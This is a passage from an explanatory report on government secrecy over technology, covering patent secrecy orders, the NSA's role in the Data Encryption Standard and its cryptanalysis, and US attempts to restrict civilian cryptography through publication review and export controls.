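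To solve this, they counted citations to the older patents that the secret inventions built on. Suppose a secret radar antenna improved on a published antenna from 1980. If the improvement had been public, other engineers might have developed it further, and their patents would probably have cited the 1980 antenna too. If secrecy prevents that work, the 1980 antenna should receive fewer citations.

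They chose their comparison group in two steps:

1. They matched each secret patent with open patents from the same technical field and year, handled by examiners who had also dealt with secret applications.
2. They then matched the older patents behind each group by field, year, and whether the owner was American or foreign. Each matched pair also had to have the same number of citations up to the year the order began.

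The main analysis included only orders that lasted more than three years. At the time, the Patent Office didn't publish an application until it granted the patent, which typically took about two years, so a short order hardly delayed disclosure. This restriction left 505 older patents that secret inventions had built on and 1,244 that open inventions had built on.

While the orders were in force, patents on secret inventions received roughly 30 to 40 percent fewer citations than those in the open group. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report a loss of 1.35 citations per patent, or 41 percent, rising to 45 percent when they include the five years after publication. They calculate these percentages from the average for both groups together, which secrecy had already lowered. Measured against the open group's average of 3.72 citations, the loss during the secret years is about 36 percent. A statistical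 model better suited to counts gives 29 percent.

Several checks support the result:

- Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected if the loss comes from delayed disclosure.
- The number of later patents with closely similar text also fell, so the result does not depend on citations alone.
- Citations fell among companies that did no research for the Defense Department, and in technical fields that had received no secrecy orders. This makes it less likely that defence firms had simply stopped patenting.
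- The researchers found no clear loss among inventors within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner, but a substantial one farther away. Nearby inventors may have learned through personal contact what distant ones would have had to read.

The matching still can't rule out hidden differences. Officials choose inventions for their military value, and research with military uses may attract fewer civilian successors even without a secrecy order. The sample also contains only orders that the government eventually lifted, after about four years on average, so it leaves out inventions that are still secret. But the two studies have different weaknesses, and both found a gap in follow-on invention, which makes that finding more credible.

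A later change in the law, which reduced secrecy, also gives some evidence. Since November 2000 the Patent Office has published most applications 18 months after filing. An article published by CEPR, a network of economists, reports that patenting and research spending rose after the change, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed early publication because they feared it would discourage inventors.

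### What carries over to firms that rely on trade secrets?

Many firms seldom patent. Gross cites historical and modern evidence that inventors leave as much as 90 percent of inventions unpatented. Neither study examined the effects of a government using another law to impose secrecy on such firms. De Rassenfosse and his co-authors also warn that their results may not apply to voluntary secrecy.

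The estimated loss of follow-on invention would probably be too high for these firms, because it compares secrecy with publication, and a firm that already hides its methods publishes little for others to build on. But its knowledge still spreads when employees talk to colleagues elsewhere or change jobs. A secrecy law that stopped that spread could do harm that neither study measured separately.

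Losing patent rights would hardly matter to such a firm, but a ban on sales would. The harm from a ban on disclosure alone would depend on whether customers can work out the secret from the product. A chemist can analyse a new compound, but a manufacturer can often sell goods without revealing how it made them.

Some firms might even gain from compulsory secrecy. Gross points out that established companies lose access to rivals' ideas but also keep their own from rivals. A company that already protects its work through secrecy gives up little, while a newcomer that needs a patent to attract investors or customers may be unable to compete.

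## What did the NSA do to the Data Encryption Standard?

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. It helped strengthen the Data Encryption Standard's internal scrambling, but it also argued for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. The NSA also asked IBM, which designed the cipher, not to explain how it had chosen the scrambling, and IBM complied for about 18 years.

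The Data Encryption Standard (DES) dates from 1977 and became the most widely used cipher in the world, largely because banks relied on it. Anyone could read how DES worked, but IBM had designed it to resist a method of breaking ciphers that was secret.

### Lucifer and the search for a public cipher

A cipher uses a key, a string of bits that the sender and receiver share, to turn a readable message into ciphertext. Before the 1970s, governments employed nearly everyone who worked seriously on ciphers. Horst Feistel joined IBM in 1968 after working on military systems for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, according to Konheim's *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*. Feistel wanted to keep computer files private. IBM applied for a patent on his design in 1971 and received it in 1974.

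IBM soon had a customer in Lloyds Bank in London, which asked the company in 1971 about securing its cash machines, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified internal NSA history (Johnson, 1998). IBM formed a team under Walter Tuchman to adapt Feistel's cipher, Lucifer, for banking. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, team member Coppersmith (1994) describes a thief who taps the line, finds the message that makes the machine pay out, and resends it until the cash is gone.

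The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set technical standards for the government's computers, wanted a cipher for unclassified federal data. It published a call for designs in May 1973 but received nothing suitable. IBM answered a second call in August 1974. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the bureau would publish the whole design, so the cipher's security had to depend only on the secrecy of the key.

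### The NSA's review

The bureau asked the NSA to judge the candidates because hardly anyone else could. Johnson reports that the NSA began work on its own cipher after the first call failed, then learned what Tuchman was doing, gave him a security clearance and brought him in to work with the agency. Dickie George, an NSA official who had served on one of the evaluation teams, gave a different account in a talk covered by Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). He said the agency decided early not to submit a design, because outsiders wouldn't trust it. Both accounts could be true if the NSA started a cipher but never submitted it.

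The NSA's staff disagreed about whether to help at all. Those who read foreign messages feared that a good public cipher would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of US officials and defence companies, which suggested that protecting American communications mattered more. The staff who favoured helping prevailed, and the agency turned to limiting the damage to its codebreaking. A single dominant standard might help with that by driving out rival ciphers, leaving fewer for the NSA to deal with. According to Johnson, the staff considered whether the standard could resist everything short of a massive search through the keys, yet stay "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" with very expensive equipment.

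The agency's behaviour fits this aim. A hidden flaw in the scrambling would have been risky, because a clever mathematician might have found it and used it against American banks. A short key mainly helps whoever can afford a machine to search through the keys, which in the 1970s favoured a rich intelligence agency.

Johnson says that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so searching for a 56-bit key is 256 times easier than searching for a 64-bit key, and a 48-bit key would have made it 256 times easier again. An earlier version of Lucifer had used a 128-bit key.

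The agency also worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes, the small lookup tables that scramble a few bits at a time. DES has eight of them, and they provide most of its resistance to mathematical shortcuts.

### Why did outsiders suspect a trap door?

On 17 March 1975 the bureau published the full design and asked for comments. Readers could see every number in the S-boxes, but not the reasons for choosing them. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a "trap door", a weakness that only the agency knew how to use.

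Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, focused on the standard's 56-bit key. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) summarises their estimate for a machine that would search for the key. The machine would cost $20 million and have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try every possible key in about a day, at roughly $5,000 per key found.

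The National Bureau of Standards held two workshops in 1976. The first used a machine for recovering DES keys as its case study, according to the bureau's report. Bureau officials said that a search with their existing equipment would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million, but that construction would take two to ten years and each search between six months and ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could complete a search in a day.

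The second workshop, held in September 1976 and reported by Branstad, Gait and Katzke, dealt with the cipher's mathematics. Participants judged DES sound, but some complained that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's testing had produced sensitive information, and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it publicly. At one of the public workshops, Tuchman said he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about.

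These answers did little to calm anyone. Diffie, Hellman and five colleagues had already worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables, so they knew the S-boxes contained deliberate structure. But someone who didn't know the secret attack might not be able to tell whether a table was built to resist it or to allow it.

The bureau approved DES in November 1976 and published it as a standard in January 1977, effective that July. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then investigated the NSA's role, along with complaints that the agency was discouraging academic work on ciphers. Its staff interviewed people on all sides and read more than 200 pages of documents. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, and "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm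 in any way". It credited IBM with all the relevant decisions. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES secure enough for at least five to ten years.

This summary included the NSA's view that a shorter key was good enough, but readers in 1978 would not have learned from it that the agency had asked for 48 bits, or that its staff had discussed keeping the cipher vulnerable to an expensive attack. Both details come from Johnson's history. Johnson is the more convincing source on this point because he was writing for cleared colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent a motive that embarrassed the agency.

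### How differential cryptanalysis works

The method IBM kept secret, *differential cryptanalysis*, breaks ciphers by tracking how a chosen difference between two inputs changes as the cipher encrypts them.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into a left and a right half and repeats the same steps in 16 rounds:

1. It copies the right half, repeating some bits so that 32 become 48.
2. It combines these with 48 bits taken from the key.
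3. It feeds the result to the eight S-boxes, six bits each. Every S-box looks up a four-bit answer.
4. It shuffles the resulting 32 bits, combines them with the left half, and swaps the two halves.

Here, "combines" means XOR, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. An attacker who knows the message but not the key gets stuck at step 2, because the unknown key bits change what enters every S-box.

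Now suppose the attacker encrypts two messages under the same key and follows only the difference between them. If one message brings the bits X to step 2 and the other brings Y, the key K changes both, but their difference stays the same:

*(X XOR K) XOR (Y XOR K) = X XOR Y*

The key cancels out. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing either input.

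An S-box does not turn a given input difference into a single output difference, but it does favour some over others. Take the first S-box, S1, and the input difference 110100, which means that two inputs disagree in their first, second and fourth bits. S1 has 64 possible inputs, and each has exactly one partner at this difference. If S1 treated all 16 possible output differences alike, each would occur four times. Biham and Shamir's table gives these counts instead:

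| Output difference | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 | 1000 | 1101 | 1111 | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Times out of 64** | 8 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

An attacker can use this unevenness to work out key bits. Suppose the attacker knows that two messages bring 000001 and 110101 to S1, before the key bits are mixed in, and sees the output difference 1101. Only eight of the 64 inputs produce that result, so only eight values of the six key bits are possible. A second pair, 100001 and 010101, with output difference 0011, allows six values. Only 010111 and 100011 fit both pairs, and a pair with another input difference can settle which is right.

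### From one S-box to 16 rounds

In the full cipher, the attacker sees only the input and output. To use this trick near the end, the attacker needs a good guess about which difference remains after the earlier rounds. Biham and Shamir found a two-round pattern that ends with the same difference it started with.

The two messages begin with identical right halves, while their left halves differ in five particular bits. In the first round the S-boxes receive the same input for both messages and give the same output, so nothing happens to the difference except that the halves swap. This always works. In the next round the five differing bits reach three neighbouring S-boxes. Sometimes all three give the same answers for both messages anyway, and the difference disappears from the output. After the swap, the messages again differ only in the same five bits on the left. The chance of this is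 the product of the chances for the three S-boxes:

*7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1/234*

Because the pattern ends where it began, an attacker can chain it. Over thirteen rounds, the pattern holds with certainty in seven and with probability 1/234 in each of the other six, so the whole chain holds with probability (1/234)^6, about 1 in 2^47.2, or one in 160 trillion.

That leaves three of the 16 rounds. The attacker can handle the last two by testing which keys fit the ciphertexts. The first round was harder, because using the pattern a seventh time would have lowered the probability to about 1 in 2^55 and made the attack slower than trying every key. Biham and Shamir solved this in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993) by choosing messages in batches of 2^13, or 8,192. Whatever the key, each batch contains 2^12 pairs that leave the first round with the right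 difference. Finding one pair that follows the whole chain therefore takes about 2^35.2 batches, or 2^48.2 messages. A second pattern with the same probability lets the attacker get more pairs from the same messages, which halves the total to about 2^47.

Biham and Shamir's attack, the first published shortcut for breaking the full cipher, needs about 140 trillion chosen messages. A search through the keys needs 2^55 attempts on average, or 36,000 trillion, which is 256 times as many. But a spy would still have preferred to search for the key. As Coppersmith points out, anyone can test keys on their own computers, whereas the chosen messages must pass through a machine that holds the secret key. If a bank's machine encrypted a million of the attacker's messages every second, encrypting them all would take about four and a half years.

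### IBM already knew

Biham and Shamir began this work in 1988, published the method in 1990, and published the attack on all 16 rounds in 1992. They noticed how well DES resisted the method. DES with randomly chosen S-boxes was very easy to break, and even reordering the existing eight could cut the number of messages the attack needed from 2^47 to 2^38. Shortly before their book went to press, Coppersmith told them that DES resisted the attack because IBM's team had known about it since 1974.

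Coppersmith published the design rules in 1994. One rule is that no input difference may lead to the same output difference in more than 16 of the 64 cases. The example above, where 110100 leads to 0010 16 times, is at that limit. Another is that inputs differing in one bit must give outputs differing in at least two bits, which quickly spreads a small difference to other S-boxes.

Another rule deals with differences that enter three neighbouring S-boxes and produce no difference in the output. IBM's designers had seen that this pattern was the attacker's best option, and they arranged the S-boxes to make it as unlikely as they could. The lowest probability they achieved was 35/8192. Sixteen years later Biham and Shamir used the same pattern in their attack and arrived at the same probability. This is strong evidence for Coppersmith's account, since the S-boxes had been public and unchanged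 since 1975.

Coppersmith explains that IBM had held back the rules because anyone who read them could have worked out the attack. After talks with the NSA, it was agreed that revealing the attack would weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. He writes that the reason for silence "lay in the hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses".

It is harder to establish who deserves credit for those strengths. Coppersmith says that IBM's team designed the S-boxes and that the NSA gave technical advice. IBM's side also insisted that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire", according to Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*. George, who had spent a year assembling the story from documents of the time, told his audience, "We had to change the S-boxes", but admitted that the notes of the NSA's teams did not always agree. Perhaps the agency tested IBM's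 tables and reported that they were too weak, and IBM then designed better ones. That would fit Tuchman's remark about a new requirement and the Senate committee's phrase "indirectly assisted", and would let both sides feel they had done the work.

When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to say.

### The short key failed first

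Diffie and Hellman were right that the DES key was too short. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $130,000 that could find a key in four and a half days on average.

The table shows how the choice between 48, 56 and 64 bits, the lengths in dispute, affected the time needed to find a key. The 56-bit times come from Diffie and Hellman's design and the foundation's machine. We divided them by 256 for 48 bits and multiplied them by 256 for 64 bits, assuming the same hardware built for a different key length.

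| Key length | Possible keys | $20 million design of 1977, all keys | $130,000 machine of 1998, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's wish) | 280 trillion | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 20 hours | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits (before the cut) | 18 million trillion | 7 months | 3 years |

DES with a 48-bit key would have offered little protection against a wealthy government from the day it appeared. A 64-bit key would probably have made it last several years longer than it did.

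The Senate committee's experts were not wrong, since they had promised only five to ten years, but people kept using DES for much longer. Diffie (1998), in a foreword to the foundation's book about its machine, predicted that this would continue, because no argument about security could outweigh the money the world had already spent on DES equipment. George conceded that the evaluators had not expected the standard to last so long and had made no provision for lengthening the key.

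Users could make up for the short key by encrypting everything three times with two or three different keys. NIST was recommending this "Triple DES" by 1999, and says that the bureau and Tuchman knew of the option in the 1970s, though the bureau did not stress it when answering its critics. Triple DES uses the original S-boxes unchanged. The scrambling that the NSA had helped to strengthen was still good enough for banks more than 20 years later, although the key length the agency had bargained for was obsolete by then.

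### An attack the S-boxes did not fully anticipate

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published *linear cryptanalysis*, a different attack that looks for simple relations between some of an S-box's input and output bits that hold noticeably more or less than half the time. In the fifth S-box, for instance, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, compared with 32 in an unbiased table. By linking such relations across the rounds, the attacker can gather statistical evidence about the key.

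Matsui's attack needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, by Coppersmith's figures. It also works with any messages whose contents the attacker knows, so the attacker doesn't have to trick the target into encrypting chosen messages. Coppersmith still considered it much harder in practice than searching for the key.

IBM's rules gave partial protection by requiring that no single output bit be close to a simple combination of input bits. They did not cover combinations of several output bits, such as the one in the fifth S-box. Coppersmith wrote that a rule covering such combinations would have made DES more resistant.

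This gap has two possible explanations. IBM and the NSA may not have known about the attack in the 1970s, or the NSA may have known and said nothing. The first seems more likely. An agency that wanted a secret way in would have gained little from an attack that required more resources than searching through 56-bit keys, and it had already obtained the shorter key by asking for it. But the second can't be ruled out, because Coppersmith refused to discuss stronger attacks.

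### How a company kept the secret without an order

Coppersmith describes discussions and a decision, and mentions no legal order. But Tuchman told the journalist Steven Levy, in a passage quoted by Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*, that the NSA had the team number its documents and lock them in safes because they were considered classified. Tuchman did not contest this, saying, "They said do it. So I did it." It is doubtful that the documents were legally classified, because officials can ordinarily classify only what the government owns or controls, and IBM's researchers had been working on a product for IBM's customers.

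IBM had reasons to stay silent, since the NSA was certifying its cipher and the government was about to make that cipher a national standard. The silence mainly hurt IBM's reputation, because the company could not release the one document that would have refuted the charge of a trap door. Without a formal order, IBM also had nothing to appeal and no statutory claim to compensation.

The secrecy did more harm to other designers, who built ciphers through the 1980s without knowing about an attack that IBM had learned to block in 1974. Biham and Shamir used the attack to break FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, with about 128 chosen messages. They broke a 16-round version of Khafre, a cipher by the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle, in about an hour on a personal computer. They also took three minutes to break the simplest version of Snefru, which Merkle had designed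 for Xerox to condense messages into short fingerprints. The secrecy may well have helped the NSA read foreign traffic, which was its purpose, but it left American companies exposed to the same attack. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say which effect was larger, or whether the Soviet Union had found the method for itself.

The secret lasted 16 years partly because so few people could have discovered it. George said that in 1972 the NSA had practically a monopoly on serious expertise in cryptography. DES ended that monopoly by giving mathematicians everywhere a strong, fully published cipher to attack, and by the late 1980s several of them were close to discovering the secret. In 1988 the Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL-4, the first version of FEAL. In 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers appeared, Sean Murphy published an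 attack on FEAL-4 that needed only 20 chosen messages.

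## Could the NSA stop civilians publishing cryptography?

The NSA could slow civilian work on ciphers but could not stop its publication. In the 1970s and 1980s, secrecy orders and requests not to publish delayed particular inventions and papers, usually for months. Export controls had more effect because they applied to products as well as papers. Until 2000, they kept strong encryption out of much of the software that American companies sold abroad.

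### The discovery that governments already had

Two people who wanted to use a cipher once had to share a secret key beforehand, for example by sending a courier. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman, the Stanford critics of the short DES key, published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. The two people openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
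2. The first secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the power 6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
3. The second secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19.
4. The first raises 19 to the power 6, and the second raises 8 to the power 15. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 2, which is their key.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but needs the 6 or the 15 to calculate the key. Finding either is easy with numbers this small but impractical for an ordinary computer if the numbers are hundreds of digits long. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a related system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a second, private key can read it.

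Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had made these discoveries first. James Ellis described the general idea, now called *public-key cryptography*, in a secret report in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie-Hellman method in 1974. GCHQ did not disclose their work until December 1997. Nobody leaked the discovery, but secrecy gave the agency a lead of only two to four years on the working methods. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA had also regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified.

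### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that its articles on encryption might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which required a licence to export weapons and technical information about them. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

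Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium in October. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, but its staff refused to say. He consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publishing was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, partly because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. So Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

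The letter also delayed the release of a report on RSA at MIT. Rivest's group had offered free copies to readers of *Scientific American*, and 7,000 people asked for one. The group held the copies back until December while MIT's lawyers considered the legal risk.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, without prompting from any NSA official. It also found that the vagueness of the rules was bad for research. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional to the extent that they restrained people from disclosing privately developed cryptographic ideas. It added that a review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards.

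The department did not publish this opinion, and a House subcommittee made it public only in February 1980. For almost two years, researchers had to worry about a rule that government lawyers had privately judged invalid. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in the month of Meyer's letter, told the subcommittee that he disagreed with the opinion and that it did not bind his agency. He relied on a 1978 appeals court decision that upheld the regulations in a case about rocket and missile parts. But that court had read the rules narrowly, as covering only information significantly related to specific items on the arms list, and the Justice Department saw no reason to change its view.

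### Two secrecy orders in 1978

George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device for encrypting computer data. A university foundation applied for the patent in October 1977, and on 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order contained no explanation of why his device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

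*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes how poorly a secrecy order fitted a university. Davida first heard of the order by telephone while students waiting in his office listened. He had to list everyone who had received his technical report, though his department's secretary might already have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked his own work.

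The university's chancellor complained to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that had funded the research. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* broke the story, and newspapers across the country then covered it. The case reached Inman only after that, and he said a middle manager had approved the order. A more senior NSA committee reviewed it and found the material was already in the open literature. The Patent Office rescinded the order in June, after eight weeks.

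The NSA may have had no authority to request that order. The NSF had paid for the work, which gave the government rights in the invention, so this was not a John Doe order. The House committee read the Invention Secrecy Act to mean that when an agency has rights in an invention, only that agency may ask for secrecy.

The other order covered a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio, which Carl Nicolai and his partners invented without government money. Time reported that the device cost about $100, much less than its competitors, and that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, both of which they declined.

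The NSA's experts disagreed about whether to impose secrecy on the scrambler. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the agency's internal history of the dispute. The directorates for research and for protecting US communications both opposed secrecy, and one senior official argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign messages wanted a secrecy order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

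Inman told *Science* that this decision was made under a stricter procedure, which he had introduced after the publicity about Davida. This conflicts with the House committee's dates, which put the two orders on or about the same day, before that publicity began.

Nicolai told the press that the order was part of a plan to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted it on 11 October 1978, less than six months after imposing it. The inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that their publicist had used the order to advertise the scrambler, by suggesting that a device the NSA wanted to suppress must be worth buying.

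Publicity worked in both cases because the NSA could not explain the danger without revealing what it could and couldn't decipher. Some of its own experts also thought the scrambler harmless. An inventor without the backing of a university or publicist might have waited much longer for a secrecy order to be lifted.

### Inman seeks new powers

An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first tried to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

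In January 1979 Inman made his case in a public speech, although the NSA had avoided publicity since its founding. He argued that civilian research could duplicate the NSA's successes in codebreaking and lead foreign governments to improve their ciphers. But he accepted that any limit on publishing in the United States should cover only a small core of critical information. He said the government should have to justify the limit to a court, perhaps a special one that could keep secrets, and should promptly compensate anyone who lost money as a result. These protections would have been stronger than those the Invention Secrecy Act gave inventors.

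The House subcommittee held hearings in February, March and August 1980, with Inman and Davida among the witnesses. In its December report, the full committee concluded that attempts to restrict civilian cryptography raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity". It found no law that gave the NSA control of such research and no evidence that private ideas about ciphers were born secret. It warned that regulations or informal agreements might give such ideas that status if Congress did nothing.

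The committee also thought the Invention Secrecy Act placed too great a burden on private inventors. It recommended that the NSA's director personally decide every request for a secrecy order, and that the State Department rewrite the arms regulations to satisfy the Constitution. It told the NSA to stop responding to manuscripts by saying it would rather the authors didn't publish but couldn't tell them why.

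The committee did credit the NSA with reducing the number of its secrecy orders. The agency had rescinded 62 in one recent year and had only seven left, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### Pressure through research grants

The NSA could also try to influence which research received public money. In April 1977 two of its officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave their agency control over work on cryptography. The NSF replied that it had already looked for such a directive covering research and found none. It agreed to send the NSA relevant grant proposals for technical comment, but kept the final decision on funding.

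In 1980 the NSA objected to Adleman's and Rivest's grant proposals to the NSF and suggested that they seek NSA support instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency might later classify his work. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the NSF approved Adleman's grant that December, on condition that he let it review any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT rejected the same wording for Rivest, who did not receive his grant until September 1981, after MIT and the NSF had agreed on different terms.

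Such pressure could delay a project only if the agency recognised the project's importance from the proposal. The NSA had already missed its best opportunity when it approved an earlier NSF grant to Rivest, which supported the work that produced RSA. It approved the grant because the application was too general for its reviewers to see the threat.

### Voluntary review

The remaining choice was cooperation. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, university administrators and people nominated by mathematics and computing societies. None of them obtained a security clearance for the work, so they had to take the NSA's account of the danger on trust.

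The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial:

1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
2. It would reply promptly, explaining any changes, cuts or delays it wanted as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who disagreed could ask for advice from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
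4. The author and the journal could publish regardless.

Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which the authors resolved with the agency. This apparent success came in a field that was unusually easy to supervise. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. The scheme also did not cover authors who did not submit their papers. The NSA's main worry was that a "blockbuster" paper might appear before its reviewers could react.

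Opinions differ on how long the arrangement worked. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) had already declared it a failure and proposed a limited system of compulsory review. Inman later said it lasted about a decade, then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

In 1989, the NSA failed to stop the release of a paper on two new ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. Merkle, by then a Xerox employee, had written the paper, and Xerox, a large government contractor, sent it to the NSA. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But someone who had received the paper for review gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

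### Export control of encryption

Unlike these earlier efforts, export control was hard for a company to ignore. A professor could give a talk without a licence and expect the government to do nothing, but a company that shipped unlicensed software to foreign customers risked prosecution and losing its export business.

In the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key is 65,536 times easier to find than a 56-bit DES key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine would have found one in about six seconds on average. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days.

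In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with programs printed in it, but required a licence for a disk containing the same programs. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, used this difference to export its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. They printed the code as a set of books and mailed them to Europe, where volunteers scanned them back into a computer.

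The government loosened the rules in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | President Bill Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop *key recovery*, a way for officials to obtain users' keys. |
| December 1998 | Companies could export 56-bit products after a single government review, without key recovery. Banks, insurers and some other customers could receive stronger ones. |
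| January 2000 | Companies could sell products with keys of any length to private customers in most countries after a review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after notifying the government. |
| October 2000 | The government removed most of the remaining delays for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. |

These changes happened because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American software firms were complaining about lost business, and courts might strike down the rules.

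### Bernstein and Junger

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle. His program turned a *hash function*, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint, into a cipher. The export rules did not generally restrict hash functions, so Snuffle showed how easily someone could get round the rules. The department replied that he needed an arms export licence, even for his academic paper. It did not concede that he could publish the paper until 1995, after he had sued, and it still required a licence for the source code.

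A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. After Clinton moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, she reached the same conclusion about the new rules in 1997. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one in May 1999.

The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The code was still protected even though a computer could also run it. The court then applied the usual tests for a licensing system that restricts speech. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. The rules set no firm deadline for a final decision if an application reached the president, and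 they did not let courts review refusals.

The ruling was narrow. The judges did not hold that all software is speech, or that the government could never restrict encryption. They expressed no opinion on *object code*, the form of a program that a machine runs directly, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. Mark and Scher nevertheless read the decision as denying object code protection. The dissenting judge thought that even source code was mainly a tool for making a computer encrypt data, and so did not deserve the special protection against prior restraints.

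The decision is not binding. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it, agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and barred anyone from citing it as precedent. The government then issued the January 2000 rules, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding it. She dismissed what was left in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. As with secrecy orders, the government relaxed a restriction before a higher court could settle whether it was lawful.

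*Junger v. Daley* (2000) did produce a binding decision, but on a narrower point. Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a licence to export it electronically. A trial judge upheld the rules in 1998 because he considered encryption source code functional rather than expressive.

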